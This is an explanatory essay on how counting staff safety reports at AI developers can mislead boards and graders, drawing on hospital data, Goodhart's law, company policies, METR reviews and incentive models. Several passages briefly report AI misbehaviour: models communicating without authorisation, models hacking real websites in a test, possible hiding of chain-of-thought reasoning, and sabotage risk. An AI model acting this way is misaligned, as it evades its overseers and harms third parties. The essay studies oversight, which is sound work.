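# How counting safety reports changes what staff at AI developers report

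## Safety reports, counts and targets

AI developers, the companies that build large AI models, give their staff ways to warn that something is unsafe, such as a hotline, a web form or a named officer. Boards, regulators and campaigners increasingly ask how many reports these channels receive, because the count seems an easy way to tell whether people speak up. But people who know they will be judged by a number can often change it without changing anything else. Researchers have studied this problem mostly in hospitals and other workplaces, and much less inside AI developers.

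A safety concern is a staff member's belief that a model, product or decision could cause harm or breaks a safety commitment, whether or not they write it down. A report is a concern that someone has recorded in a channel where it can be counted. The report count is the number of reports in a period, for a person, a team or a company.

### From a doubt to a line in a board summary

In a hypothetical case, an engineer suspects that colleagues ran a pre-release safety test on an older version of a model instead of the version about to go to customers. If so, the passing result applies to a version that nobody will use.

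An engineer might first raise a concern by asking a teammate in a chat message whether anyone reran a test on the final version. The concern is now in writing, but nobody could count it without reading thousands of other messages. Many real concerns go no further. After the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned publicly in September 2026, staff at several AI companies discussed the risks in office messaging channels, encrypted chats and private dinners, according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Some also went straight to top executives. None of these conversations would appear in a count of safety reports unless someone also filed a report.

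The teammate doesn't know the answer, so the engineer opens a ticket, a numbered entry with a date and an owner in the software that the testing team uses to track its work. The concern can now be counted, but whether anyone counts it depends on the ticket's label. If the engineer labels it "rerun evaluation" instead of "safety concern", it is grouped with routine tasks and not counted as a safety report, even if the description is identical.

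Suppose the testing team closes the ticket with a note that the two versions are nearly identical. The engineer disagrees and reports the concern to the hotline. A compliance officer logs the report and does triage, the initial sorting that decides which reports get a full review. The report is confidential if the officer knows the engineer's name but keeps it from everyone else, and anonymous if even the officer doesn't know who wrote it. The same concern now appears in two records, and there will be a third if the teammate also files a report.

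Some weeks later, the board's quarterly summary contains the line "Safety concerns: 14 new, 11 closed". The engineer's doubt is counted as one of the 14 new concerns, or possibly as two. The directors can't tell from that line whether a concern is about a botched safety test or a broken link in a policy document.

When a company starts counting a concern can change the total a great deal. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), for instance, steers AI safety concerns towards ordinary work discussions first and has the compliance team track those that staff escalate. A count of escalated concerns would therefore leave out any that colleagues had settled among themselves.

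### Indicator, target, reward

Directors who read the count of safety reports, and perhaps ask why it changed, are using it as an indicator. If they set a level to reach, such as 20 reports a quarter, the count becomes a target. Once pay, promotion or reputation depends on the count, it carries a reward, or a penalty if it moves the wrong way.

Scholars of public administration divide the subject in much the same way. *Performance management and Public Service Improvement*, from the Welsh policy institute PPIW, cites a scheme that separates measurement, target-setting, and rewards or sanctions. It also cites a point by the political scientist Christopher Hood and colleagues that different bodies can do these jobs. This matters for AI developers because a company might count reports only to monitor the number, while a campaign group uses the count to rank developers. If investors read the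 ranking, the count affects the company's reputation even though nobody inside the company chose to reward it.

Hood also argued that a number's effects depend on how it is used. *Improving the Understanding and Use of Performance Indicators in Public Sector Management*, a British REF summary of what that research achieved, distinguishes between using numbers as targets, as rankings and as background intelligence. It credits Hood with demonstrating that some effects of one use don't carry over to the others. One example is the threshold effect, in which people ease off once they have reached the target. REF summaries are written to show research in a good light, and Hood's own article, *Public Management by Numbers as a Performance-Enhancing Drug*, is more cautious. It presents the idea as a hypothesis, along with a second hypothesis that the effects also vary with the surrounding culture.

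It also matters whether reports are counted by individual, team or company. An engineer may file one report a year or none, so a single extra report can double the score, and luck will outweigh most real differences between people. Crediting individuals also requires someone to know who filed each report, which is awkward when reports are anonymous. Team counts put pressure on managers, who strongly influence whether their staff feel able to file at all. Company counts are steadier but need to be divided by the number of staff, since 14 reports from 200 people and 14 from 5,000 are very different results. A chief executive with a company-wide target will probably hand each team a share of it, so the levels are hard to keep separate in practice.

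### Three unknowns behind one number

Ara Darzi's group at Imperial College London analysed 5.9 million incident reports from English hospitals. The rate of reporting, as Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) put it in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, reflects the true number of incidents and also the reporting behaviour and culture of the hospital. It helps to split behaviour into noticing and reporting, which gives a simple product:

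C = P × n × r

C is the report count, P the number of problems that exist, n the share of those problems that somebody notices, and r the share of noticed problems that somebody reports. (The formula assumes one report per problem. Duplicates and false alarms come on top.)

Two invented companies, Alder and Birch, show how little C reveals by itself.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Problems that exist (P) | 40 | 400 |
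| Share noticed (n) | 75% | 30% |
| Share of noticed problems reported (r) | 80% | 20% |
| Reports (C) | 24 | 24 |
| Problems with no report | 16 | 376 |

Both boards show 24 reports. Alder has few problems and its staff report most of them, while Birch has ten times as many and its staff miss or fail to report nearly all of them. Working out P from the 24 reports requires outside information about n and r, such as an audit that looks for problems independently and then checks how many staff had already reported.

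Hospital data give some idea of what affects these factors. Howell and colleagues compared reporting rates with a national staff survey and found higher rates where staff said their hospital encouraged reporting (a correlation of 0.26) and lower rates where they said it punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). These correlations are weak and don't establish cause, but their direction is what one would expect if fear lowers r. *From Safety Culture Assessment to Organisational Priorities*, a study of surgical departments, found that more experienced professionals had higher odds of having reported at least one incident in the past year. Perhaps they recognise more of what they see, which would raise n. They may also know the reporting procedure better or feel more confident, which would raise r, or they may have been present at more incidents. The study did not test these explanations,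 and it is hard to tell which factor is at work even in a setting that researchers can survey closely.

### When looking harder raises the count

If Birch makes its hotline more trustworthy, changes nothing else, and r rises from 20% to 40%, the count doubles to 48 while the number of problems stays at 400. This is the detection effect, in which the count rises because people look harder or report more readily, even though the number of problems does not rise.

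Doctors call a similar problem surveillance bias. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rating hospital quality means asking the right questions* (2011) quotes the surgeon Elliott Haut and the safety researcher Peter Pronovost: "the more you look, the more you find." Their example was blood clots in deep veins. Clinicians who order more scans find more clots, and *Evaluation of surveillance bias* (2013) explains that this diligence makes their hospital look worse on a standard measure of quality.

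Changes in reporting can have a very large effect on counts. Howell and colleagues found that English hospitals filed 66,931 incident reports with the national system between 2003 and 2005, and 1,093,091 in 2013 alone. The increase came from the spread of the system, government pressure for attention to safety, and staff's greater willingness to report, rather than from an equal rise in danger. On a much smaller scale, *Patient safety in the operating room* attributes a rise in reports after a safety programme to changed reporting behaviour, helped by a new electronic form. That explanation is plausible but not proven, because it relies partly on other studies' findings.

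A manager who mistakes better detection for a decline in safety may cancel a programme that works. The review *Injury prevention in fatigue-prone nursing environments* calls this the reporting paradox. It recommends measuring the reporting rate before a programme starts and tracking independent safety indicators alongside it, which is sound advice. But it also tells institutions to interpret an early rise in reports as better detection rather than worsening safety. This goes too far, because safety can worsen at the same time.

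Organisations in the English health service appoint Freedom to Speak Up guardians to hear staff concerns. The National Guardian's Office, in *Speaking up annual data report published* (2025), announced the highest number of cases since the programme began, but also reported that confidence in organisations to address concerns was declining. Growing trust doesn't fit these findings well. Staff may have had more problems to report, or they may have found guardians more easily because more guardians now work full-time, but the total number of cases can't show which.

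### What zero means

Low counts are just as hard to interpret. C is the product of three factors, so it falls to zero if there are no problems, if nobody notices them, or if nobody is willing to report them. Between April 2018 and March 2019, one English hospital trust recorded a single speaking-up case and another recorded 270, according to *Speaking up in the NHS in England 2018/19*, from the National Guardian's Office. Trusts differ in size, but having only one case does not necessarily mean that the first trust was the safest in the country. According to the surgical study mentioned above, staff can also think well of safety in their department and still report little.

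How much directors can learn from a month with no reports depends on how likely a problem is to produce a report. That chance is 0.75 × 0.8, or 60%, at Alder and 0.3 × 0.2, or 6%, at Birch. Suppose ten problems arise in a month and each is reported or not independently of the others. The chance of no reports is then (1 − nr)¹⁰. For Alder this is about 1 in 10,000, so a month with no reports is strong evidence that the number of problems was not ten. For Birch it is 54%, so its directors would learn almost nothing from such a month.

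### Goodhart's law and two opposite distortions

So far nobody has had a reason to manipulate the count. When somebody does, Goodhart's law applies: a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once it becomes a target. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who describes its origin in *Goodhart's law* (2018). In the early 1970s, central banks that wanted to control inflation began to set targets for the money supply. Each chose the measure of the money supply that had moved most steadily with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst in the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked, in what he meant as a "humorous, throwaway line", that a steady pattern in past data "will tend to collapse" when someone uses it to control events.

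The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave Goodhart's law its popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about audits of British universities. Manheim and Garrabrant note in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) that a similar law by the psychologist Donald Campbell arguably came first, and that people have stretched Goodhart's law so far that its meaning may be ambiguous.

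Goodhart describes two mechanisms that apply to safety reports. People change their behaviour to meet the target, and the authority that set it may ignore suspected manipulation because it wants to announce a success. For example, a board that has publicly promised 20 reports a quarter has little reason to check what they contain.

Goodhart's law does not always hold. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) cites mathematical work in which it holds or fails depending on how common extreme values are in the goal, compared with extreme values in the gap between the goal and the measure. The law seems likely to hold for counts of each person's reports. An engineer might find two or three serious problems in a year, but one who wants a bonus can file fifty trivial tickets in an afternoon, so the people with the highest counts may well have reached them by filing trivial tickets.

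The distortion depends on whether staff are rewarded for more reports or for fewer. Suppose Alder's board wants more and sets a target of 48, twice the present 24. Alder has only 40 problems, 16 of them still unreported, so up to 16 of the new reports could be real, but at least eight must be padding, such as duplicates, trivia or one fault split into several tickets. There will probably be more than eight, since padding takes less effort than finding a problem that everyone else has missed. If six of the original 24 reports described something serious, adding 24 trivial ones would cut the serious share from 25% to 12.5%, and whoever does triage would have to read twice as much to find the same six.

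Birch's board wants fewer reports and sets a target of 12. The company could reach it by removing half of its 400 problems, which would be slow and expensive. It could also let r fall from 20% to 10%, which might only take a few managers showing impatience when someone mentions the hotline. Running fewer tests would lower the count too, because it lowers n, as would filing the engineer's doubt under "rerun evaluation". Clark (2011) reported in *Pronovost* that Haut and Pronovost feared a similar problem in hospitals, where tying payments to low complication figures can put the hospitals that look hardest for complications at a disadvantage.

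An AI developer may face both pressures at once if a campaigner takes a high count as a sign of openness and an investor takes it as a sign of danger. Neither can interpret the count reliably without knowing P, n and r. England's hospital regulator was already examining reporting rates to assess the safety of hospitals when Howell and colleagues advised against using them that way.

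## What AI companies, laws and outside graders count

An AI developer's report count depends on rules the company writes for itself. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published policies for staff to raise concerns about AI safety. As of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not, according to *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a non-profit that supports people who raise concerns from inside AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic define a report differently, so their totals would not be directly comparable even if both companies released them.

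### OpenAI: concerns that staff escalate

OpenAI's thirteen-page policy of January 2026 replaced a three-page version from 2024. It separates misconduct, which mostly means breaking the law or company rules, from AI safety concerns. An AI safety concern is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could pose a risk of harm to customers, third parties or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. An employee could use this category to report a model that produces dangerous answers, or a gap in red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

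The line between misconduct and AI safety concerns is unclear. OpenAI lists intentional violations of its AI safety policies under misconduct, but noncompliance with its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for severe risks, under AI safety concerns. If an engineer suspects that colleagues ran a safety test on an old version of a model, the report could go under either heading, depending partly on whether the engineer thinks it was intentional. Directors who see only the total for AI safety concerns would miss a report filed under misconduct.

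OpenAI prefers ordinary work discussions to escalation because judging a safety concern takes a lot of context. It also asks staff who disagree with a decision to consider whether colleagues made it with good intent, sound reasoning and meaningful debate. If they did, disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong.

That advice is sensible for a company where people argue about model risks every day, but it probably also lowers r, the share of noticed problems that somebody reports. The effect may be strongest where colleagues were sincere and careful but wrong.

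Managers can raise the count. OpenAI expects them to take concerns seriously and pass issues on promptly, so a worry that an engineer mentions in a weekly meeting could become a report without the engineer filing anything. Two teams with identical worries could then have different counts because one manager forwards everything and the other prefers to resolve concerns within the team.

Staff can escalate a concern to the compliance team or to the Integrity Line, a hotline managed by the same team that accepts anonymous reports. Compliance tracks each concern and reviews it with subject experts. The reviewers assess whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. They may conclude that this has happened and stop there, or they may take the matter to senior leadership, an internal safety advisory group or the board's Safety and Security Committee.

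OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation, which limits what anyone can learn from the number of closed cases. In a misconduct case, an investigator tries to determine whether someone broke a law or rule, so the company could calculate the share of reports that proved correct. A closed AI safety concern might only mean that the appropriate people had already thought about the issue, and they could still have reached the wrong answer.

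OpenAI's published deadlines also apply only to misconduct reports. It aims to acknowledge those within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days. For AI safety concerns, it promises help with "timely consideration" and a message to anonymous reporters when the review ends, but sets no number of days. AIWI praises the new deadlines without mentioning that they don't cover safety concerns. A board that tracked the average time to a first reply could see an excellent result based mostly on complaints about harassment and expenses.

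AIWI judged that OpenAI had significantly or partially addressed 8 of the 13 recommendations AIWI had made earlier. But it found no performance indicators for the reporting system and no commitment to report regularly on the system's use to the board, employees or the public. AIWI accepts that OpenAI may do some of this without mentioning it in the policy. Outsiders know that the compliance team tracks every escalated concern, but not how many there are or who sees the total.

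A count of escalated concerns will miss important observations that nobody escalates. In a follow-up to a letter of August 10, 2026, the US congressman Greg Casar pressed Anthropic on its rules for escalating incidents. He cited OpenAI's recent admission that an internal team had observed unauthorised communication by the company's models as early as late May, but that nobody had escalated its significance. The team saw the behaviour but may not have understood it, so it is hard to say whether this was a failure of noticing or of reporting.

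### Anthropic: suspected breaches of one policy

The channel that Anthropic has described in most detail is narrower. It covers suspected noncompliance with the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks from its models. Anthropic published the channel's rules in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that other kinds of wrongdoing fall under separate policies that the company had not published.

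Staff can report anonymously through a system from the hotline company NAVEX. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive who runs the scaling policy, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer's conduct.

Under these rules, which Anthropic updated in February 2026, an informal conversation is not a report until someone submits it as one. The engineer could convince a manager that the safety test is outdated without adding to the count. There is a good case for this rule, because it lets people think aloud without setting off an investigation. But the count then leaves out problems that people raise only in conversation, whether those problems are solved or dropped.

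In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July, Anthropic promises to investigate reports promptly and to document both the reports and the findings. It also promises the board quarterly updates on reports of potential noncompliance, "whether substantiated or not". Because the updates include unsubstantiated reports, investigators can't lower the total the board sees by confirming fewer breaches.

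If Anthropic substantiates a report and finds a material safety risk, it will notify the board promptly and may also tell the public. About once a year, it will commission an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. A reviewer could check that the quarterly updates took place, but wouldn't have to establish whether staff are keeping concerns to themselves, because the review covers procedures rather than outcomes.

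Anthropic's voluntary commitments page describes an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its scaling policy, as well as a route for emergency alerts and a general forum for sharing concerns. The quarterly updates cover potential noncompliance, so they might not show a rise in concerns raised in the general forum.

What counts as noncompliance also depends on what the company has promised. Before February 2026, Anthropic committed to measures that would reduce the risk from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever other developers did. It now separates its own plans from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it says are not hard commitments.

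An employee who believes that the company's protections fall well short of the industry recommendations has a safety concern, but may have no breach to report under the new policy. Under the earlier policy, the same belief might have been a noncompliance report. The new policy can also raise the count, because it adds duties that the company could fail to meet, such as publishing a detailed risk report every three to six months. Anthropic issued five versions of the policy between February and July 2026, so anyone comparing one quarter's total with the next would need to check whether the rules had changed in between.

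The policy may also increase n, the share of problems that somebody notices. Anthropic promises to share its complete risk reports with at least 200 employees, and versions with minimal redactions with all staff who have regular clearance. More readers make it more likely that somebody will spot a wrong claim, and any resulting rise in reports would be a detection effect.

### "No reports" in an outside review

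The best-known public figure from one of these channels is zero, and it comes from METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities. In 2025 METR reviewed Anthropic's assessment of the risk that two of its models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, might commit sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic had concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and METR agreed that it was low.

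For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR asked Anthropic whether any employee had blown the whistle about the risk assessment or the documents behind it. Anthropic replied that its whistleblowing policies applied to the assessment and that it had received no reports of noncompliance with its scaling policy related to sabotage risks or the measures against them.

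METR asked about whistleblowing in general, but Anthropic's reply covered only suspected breaches of its scaling policy on one subject. The figure would not include an employee who thought the assessment was overconfident but saw no breach of the policy.

A definition can exclude safety concerns from the count. Suppose an AI developer's staff have 100 safety concerns in a quarter.

| What somebody counts | Number |
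|---|---|
| All safety concerns, including those that staff only mention to colleagues | 100 |
| Concerns that staff enter in a formal channel | 30 |
| Formal reports that allege a breach of the scaling policy | 8 |
| Reports of such a breach that relate to sabotage by AI models | 0 |

The company could truthfully tell a reviewer that it had received no reports of sabotage-related noncompliance in the same quarter that its staff filed 30 reports on other subjects. Nothing suggests that this happened at Anthropic, but readers can't rule it out because METR's account doesn't give the period that the statement covers or the total number of noncompliance reports on other subjects.

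Even within its narrow scope, the count of zero is weak evidence unless staff were likely to report a breach. Birch's directors would learn little from a month without reports for the same reason.

The review also gives a reason for caution about reading too much into an absence of noncompliance reports. METR had asked how far Anthropic's training put pressure on the models' chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. Such pressure might teach a model to hide what it is doing. Anthropic first indicated that the pressure was negligible. When METR asked for details, the company investigated further, found evidence that the amount may not have been negligible, and revised parts of its assessment. This was not necessarily a breach of any policy, so it is consistent with an absence of noncompliance reports, but it shows that a specific question from outside can turn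 up a relevant fact when no one has filed a report.

METR also tried a check that could help reviewers interpret a count of zero reports. It asked to interview employees who had not seen the company's answers to a list of assumptions about the models. Anthropic invited volunteers on its internal messaging system and let METR contact them and other employees privately. METR had completed only one interview by the time it published, and noticed no substantial inconsistencies. The interviews were about the assumptions rather than whistleblowing, but a reviewer could use the same method to ask staff whether they had held back a report. Volunteers may be unusually comfortable speaking to outsiders, so choosing some interviewees at random would be better.

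METR recommended that Anthropic put more effort into gathering and documenting incidents and sharing them with reviewers, so that claims of "not finding any concerning incidents" would be more convincing. The advice was about incidents in general, but the same reasoning applies to staff reports, because a company that says it found nothing has to show how it searched for problems.

Events in 2026 seemed to support the advice. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic had run a test in which models had unintended internet access 141,006 times, and that they hacked real websites in three known incidents. The company did not notice until events at OpenAI led it to search its past records, so a count of known incidents made before that search would have included none of these.

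Incident counts also depend on how much a company monitors. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on the later model Claude Opus 4.6, recommended that Anthropic expand monitoring of its coding tool, Claude Code, from 10% to closer to 100%. Wider monitoring would probably find more incidents even if the model stayed the same.

METR's 2026 review does not mention noncompliance reports or whistleblowing. Anthropic's scaling policy requires the company to tell its board about noncompliance reports every quarter, but does not commit it to publishing their number, and the policy itself gives no figures. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, has an appendix section on how external users can report problems, but its contents list includes no section on noncompliance reports from staff. A longer risk report, published in August, has 186 pages and covers events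 up to July 15.

The 2026 review also describes a survey in which Anthropic asked 16 employees whether Claude Opus 4.6, with better tools around it, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The company's risk assessment relied mainly on the result that none of them thought it could. In the first round, three had answered that this was likely and two that it was already possible, but all five changed their answers after the company followed up with them.

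Staff who were asked again about their alarming answers may have misunderstood the question the first time. METR worried that the follow-up could have put pressure on them, but was very uncertain how much this mattered without a fuller description of the process. Staff who had given reassuring answers apparently weren't asked again, so any mistakes in their answers would have stayed in the data. The same could happen with safety reports if a company asks people to reconsider the alarming ones and accepts the rest as they are.

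### What campaigners and graders ask for

AIWI campaigns for AI companies to be more open about their whistleblowing systems, and grades the companies by level. At Level 0, a company discloses little more than that it has a policy. Level 1 requires it to publish the policy. Level 2, which AIWI calls effectiveness transparency, requires evidence of how the system works in practice. AIWI's *AI Companies* grades six developers and places none of them at Level 2. Its table lists Anthropic's policy as unpublished, but Anthropic has since published it.

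The number of reports received and resolved is AIWI's first example of a Level 2 metric, and it comes with the warning that a low number is not necessarily good. The other examples are:

- summaries of outcomes and of what the company put right
- retaliation complaints, and the share of reporters who later left
- reporters' satisfaction with the process, and how often they appeal
- the percentage of anonymous reports over time
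- surveys of whether staff know, understand and trust the system

Together these metrics are much more informative than a count. The staff surveys are probably the most valuable, because they reach people who never filed a report and so give direct evidence about r. Satisfaction scores cover only people who did report. None of the metrics measures P, the number of problems that exist, so a company at Level 2 would still need audits or tests to find out how many problems its reporting channel misses.

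Several of the metrics are also ambiguous. AIWI treats the share of reports made anonymously as an indicator of trust, but a rising share could mean either that staff have become more afraid to give their names or that frightened people who used to stay silent now trust the hotline enough to use it. The share of reporters who leave is hard to interpret when few people report. If four people file reports and one resigns, the rate is 25%, even if that person left for a better job. A company would need to compare the figure with the departure rate among similar staff who had not reported.

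Small numbers also create a privacy problem. If a company publishes the outcomes of two reports in a year when everyone knows about one disputed model launch, colleagues may guess who wrote one of them. Publishing combined figures for several years would help, although readers would learn about any change later.

AIWI grades only transparency, so a company can score well even if its published figures show unhappy reporters and cases of retaliation. This design is sensible because the grade gives a company no reason to push its report count up or down. But once the figures are public, other people can use them to rank companies, and they may overlook AIWI's warning about low numbers.

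Companies elsewhere often publish whistleblowing statistics. AIWI cites a 2024 study of 70 Dutch companies in which 54% did so, mostly in their annual reports. It also argues that more reports can be a healthy sign, citing evidence from US companies that links higher report volumes with fewer fines and lawsuits. AIWI is less persuasive when it suggests that companies that don't take such measurements probably don't care much about their whistleblowing systems. A small developer might learn more from interviewing its few reporters than from calculating percentages. A company may also do more than it publishes, as AIWI accepts in OpenAI's case.

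Publishing the figures could change them. AIWI advises people considering an internal report to find out whether the company measures and shares how well its system performs, so credible figures may encourage some of them to come forward. AIWI also recommends that they consult an independent lawyer before escalating a high-stakes concern, and it runs a service that lets them ask outside experts questions anonymously. Some concerns will end there because the expert's answer is reassuring, and others may go straight to a regulator. Both outcomes lower the internal count, but only going to a regulator suggests a problem with the internal channel.

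The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, grades AI companies in its AI Safety Index. Its survey for the winter 2025 edition asked companies for a link to their public whistleblowing policy (Future of Life Institute, 2025). The institute defined this as the formal, documented rules on how an organisation handles whistleblowing, including which concerns people can report and who can report them. Anyone can check whether a policy is public, so this is a fairer basis for comparison than a report count that each company defines for itself. But a company can meet the standard with a well-written policy that nobody uses.

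Graders who want to look beyond documents usually have to rely on public cases, such as lawsuits or open resignations. A company with no known cases may treat its critics well, but it may also have scared them or paid them generously to keep quiet, or be too small for journalists to notice. Without figures on internal reports and some idea of how willing staff are to speak, a grader has no good reason to award points for the absence of scandal.

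### California and the European Union

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large frontier developers, the biggest companies that train the most advanced models, to give "covered employees" an anonymous internal reporting channel. These employees are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can use the channel to report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act.

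The company must update the reporter every month on the investigation and what it has done. At least once a quarter, it must share the disclosures and its responses with officers and directors, except any accused of wrongdoing in the report. This is more useful than a duty to share only a total, because directors can read what people reported and judge for themselves how serious it is.

Counting only the reports that the law covers gives yet another total. A software engineer with no role in safety may not be a covered employee, and a worry about misleading chatbot answers may fall far short of catastrophic risk. Companies can open the channel to more people than the law requires. AIWI notes that OpenAI lets any employee use its anonymous channel for concerns under the Act, but that its policy doesn't explicitly commit to the monthly updates or the quarterly reports to directors, though the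 company may provide both in practice. If one developer counts only what the law covers and another counts everything that arrives through its hotline, the second will appear to have far more concerned staff.

SB 53 should also lead to some public figures. From January 1, 2027, it requires California's Attorney General to produce an annual report with anonymised and aggregated information about reports from covered employees. The figures will cover reports that the Attorney General's office has reviewed, so they will not show how many concerns companies received internally. A high number could mean that internal channels are failing and employees are going to the state instead, or equally that more employees have heard of the state hotline, particularly in the first few years. Aggregation protects the people who report, but it may also prevent readers from telling which developer the reports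 are about.

The European Union takes a softer approach. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. The safety and security chapter asks companies to promote a healthy risk culture. Its example indicators include that staff actively use internal reporting channels and the company acts appropriately on the reports, and that anonymous surveys find staff are comfortable raising concerns and know how to do so.

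The phrase "actively use" makes the number of reports an indicator under the Code, which sets no target. The Code still favours a higher count, and a channel that nobody uses would be hard to present as healthy. In METR's review, by contrast, Anthropic's statement that it had received no reports of a certain kind naturally suggested that nothing was wrong. A developer that answers to both audiences has a reason to emphasise total use when it reports in Europe and the absence of serious allegations when it writes a risk assessment. Both statements could be true, but a reader who saw only one would get a distorted picture.

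The best feature of the European text is that it pairs channel use with anonymous surveys. If reports fall while staff remain comfortable raising concerns, there may be less to report, but fear is a more likely explanation if staff have also become less comfortable. For the comparison to work, companies would have to ask the same questions each year, and staff would have to believe that the survey was anonymous.

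### Individual staff and performance reviews

There is no public evidence that any AI developer judges individual staff by the number of safety concerns they raise. Neither OpenAI's policy nor Anthropic's scaling policy sets a quota or offers a bonus for reports. Anonymous channels would also make such a scheme difficult. OpenAI says it can't access the data that would identify an anonymous user of its Integrity Line, so it couldn't credit that person with a report unless they gave up their anonymity.

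A manager can still informally count someone's reports for or against them. OpenAI bans retaliation, which it defines to include isolating a person or reducing their responsibilities, but not "honest feedback or performance management". Without some exclusion like this, a weak employee could avoid criticism by filing a report. But if an engineer slows a launch by raising a safety concern and a manager marks them down for the delay, the low rating could be honest feedback or retaliation, and the written review may look the same in both cases.

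The closest documented practice is at Microsoft, which develops AI models, though it concerns computer security rather than AI safety. In 2024, after a US government review board criticised its security culture, Microsoft began to tie security to pay and performance reviews. Its president, Brad Smith, told a congressional committee in June that cybersecurity would determine one third of the individual performance element of senior leaders' bonuses. In August its chief people officer, Kathleen Hogan, told staff that security would become a core priority for every employee and that they would discuss their contribution to it in performance reviews. Microsoft reported in April 2025 that every employee had a security priority tied to their reviews.

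This scheme rewards a contribution that a manager has to judge, and no published version of it counts reports. An employee could satisfy it by fixing old code or by delaying a product until it was secure. That flexibility makes it harder to game than a quota, since fifty trivial tickets should not impress a manager who reads them. It also makes the result depend heavily on the manager. A manager with 20 reviews to write and little time may well ask how many security bugs each person filed, which would reward the team for the number of reports even though the company's leaders never decided to do so.

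## Models of rewarding staff for the number of reports

A manager who judges engineers by how many security bugs they file is rewarding the part of their job that is easiest to count. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) contains the best-known economic model of this situation. It opens with the example of paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics argue that teachers will then drill the basic skills that tests cover and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and clear writing. Factory workers paid per item may likewise make more goods of worse quality, or neglect the machines.

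### One engineer and two tasks

In the model, a worker divides time among several tasks, and the employer can measure results for only some of them. The employer pays a fixed wage plus a rate for each unit of the measured result. The worker doesn't mind working up to a point, so does a reasonable amount for the fixed wage alone and divides that work among the tasks as the employer asks. But attention is limited, and an hour spent on one task makes an hour on any other more burdensome.

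Suppose an engineer spends ten hours a week on safety work and can use them to file reports or to investigate one hard problem, such as a suspicion that a model behaves differently when it is being tested. The company can count reports, but it can't easily measure an investigation that may produce nothing for weeks. If the company pays a bonus for each report, the simplest version of the incentive model predicts that the engineer will move every hour to filing, however small the bonus. The engineer also works longer in total, so the manager sees more reports and a harder-working engineer, although the investigation has stopped.

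Most people would not switch so completely, because they care about some problems for their own sake. Suppose the engineer values the first hour of investigation each week at $100, the second at $90, and so on down to $10 for the tenth. Without a bonus, the engineer spends all ten hours on the investigation. A bonus worth $35 per hour of filing moves three of those hours to filing, and one worth $75 moves seven. If the investigation needs 30 hours and the launch is six weeks away, the engineer finishes before the launch under the smaller bonus but a month after it under the larger one.

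Holmstrom and Milgrom also derive how large the reward should be when nobody can measure the second task. As long as the worker does some of both, the best reward is positive only if this expression is:

B₁ − d × B₂

B₁ is the value to the company of one more hour of filing, B₂ is the value of one more hour of investigating, and d is the number of investigating hours that an extra hour of filing displaces. The net value of an extra hour of filing is therefore B₁ − dB₂. Suppose B₁ is $100 and B₂ is $300. If an hour of filing displaces half an hour of investigation, the net value is −$50, and the company should pay nothing for reports even though every hour of filing is useful. If it displaces only a tenth of an hour, the net value is $70 and some reward makes sense. Filing can also help investigation, for example by giving the engineer access to logs that speed it up. Then d is negative and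 the case for a reward is stronger. In the full formula, the reward is also smaller when workers dislike risk and luck has a large effect on the measure, as it does on individual report counts.

Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a case in which the best reward is zero. A homeowner can check whether a builder finishes on time but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without that care, the homeowner should pay a fixed price with no bonus for speed, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. This works only if the builder takes some care without extra pay. That assumption seems fair for people who chose to work on AI safety, but less so for engineers whose promotion depends on shipping products.

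The model is less worrying for a company whose staff already know of many unreported problems. At Birch, the invented company with 400 problems, staff noticed 120 and reported only 24. Filing the other 96 would take little time away from investigation, so d is close to zero and a reward could do a lot of good, unless staff had kept quiet for fear of retaliation. At Alder, staff had left only six known problems unreported. With a large reward, they would soon run out of known problems to report, and the company would start paying for padding.

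Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest separating tasks into different jobs, with strong incentives for work that is easy to measure and weak ones for work that is not. An AI developer could reward one team for the number of standard tests it reruns and pay its investigators a fixed salary. But they caution that employers can't separate some tasks, such as producing a lot and producing it well. Reporting has the same problem, because the person who notices a flaw also decides how carefully to check it before writing it up.

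### Penalties for staying silent

A company can also get too many reports by punishing people who fail to file them. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, modelled this with banks, which must tell the US government about transactions that look like money laundering. The model has five main assumptions:

- A short report can't convey everything the bank knows, so the government has to act on whether a report exists.
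- The government fines a bank for failing to report a transaction that turns out to be laundering, but not for reporting an innocent customer.
- The bank is never certain, because any transaction could be laundering.
- The bank has two jobs: monitoring every transaction and picking out the suspicious ones.
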